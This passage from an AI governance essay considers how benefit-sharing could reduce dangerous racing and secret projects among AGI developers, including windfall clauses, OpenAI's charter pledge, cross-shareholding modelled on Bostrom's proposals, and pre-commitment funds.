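A winner with $1 trillion can cheaply compensate the loser, but this doesn't stop either developer from wanting to be the only one working in secret. The winner would have to give away more than 90 percent of the prize to remove that temptation, because a risk-averse developer hardly notices losing the first few hundred billion. Making the commercial path more valuable works better, because a founder who already expects several billion dollars from it has less to gain from secrecy, even without any promise from a rival.

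A windfall commitment is a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, made before those profits exist. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one for AI companies, called the windfall clause, which would apply once a company's profits reached a substantial share of world output. Companies might sign because the promise could bring them goodwill right away and would cost them nothing unless they became immensely rich.

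Such a promise would do a lot of good if a winner kept it, but it would do little to change a rival's choice. A tenth of $1 trillion, divided among eight billion people, is $12.50 each. Divided among 1,000 leading people at rival companies, the same $100 billion would give each of them $100 million, about the amount needed to make openness the better response to a secret project. But paying rivals would be much harder to defend in public than a gift to humanity.

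In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This could prevent a dangerous race in the last few years before AGI, but OpenAI has to know about a project before it can decide whether to help.

### Shares in a rival's success

Companies could also align their interests by owning shares in each other, as Bostrom suggests. In the racing model, these holdings would have to be large to reduce the risk much. If each of two companies owns a third of the other and cares only about average profit, a company gets two thirds of the prize when it wins and one third when its rival does. A rival's success is then worth half as much as its own, so e is 0.5. With public information, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent. With holdings of 10 percent, e is 0.89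 and the risk falls only to 63 percent.

Google has invested in Anthropic, so at least one such link already exists, though only in one direction. Stakes of a third would probably alarm antitrust regulators, since companies with such large stakes in each other would also have less reason to compete on price. More risk-averse people would need smaller stakes, because even a modest share of an enormous prize would be worth a lot to them.

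*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) extends the idea to countries. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them. The companies could also put many of their data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise.

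Bostrom admits that owning shares would not at present be enough to make America's rivals give up their own AGI projects. A foreign government may fear that the United States will restrict its access to the best systems, even if it receives dividends. But he thinks shared ownership could make rivals hurry less, and might persuade them to step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. He also notes that today's mixture of listed companies and private investment already provides some of these benefits. Since he wrote, Anthropic's listing has moved it closer to his model.

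Shares in a company developing AGI would discourage a secret project by giving outsiders something to lose if the company's leaders took the AGI for themselves, and by letting the leaders profit from AGI without doing so. But shareholders wouldn't own part of whatever the leaders did with a hidden copy of the company's model. Wide ownership also can't satisfy people who care mainly about being richer or more powerful than everyone else.

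### Making the promise last

A government or company could share benefits other than money, such as medical discoveries, defensive technology or access to its models. It could offer older or specialised versions of the models, monitor their use and cut off anyone who misused them. These precautions make sharing safer for the giver but less reassuring to the receiver, who might lose access if the giver changed its mind. A rival asked to abandon its own AGI project would probably also want a share of the power, such as a vote on how the system is used or a technology that the giver can't take back.

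A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could also break a sincere promise without fear of punishment, so rivals may give up little in return for the promise.

The parties could reduce this problem by exchanging something valuable before they know who will win. Two developers could each put $100 million into a fund that pays whichever of them loses, or take small steps towards openness that each can reverse if the other doesn't follow. The fund would be enough to compensate a loser in the earlier example, but only if banks and courts still worked after the winner had AGI, so that the loser could collect and spend the money. These arrangements are therefore more useful against a rival that might become very rich than against one that might take over the state.
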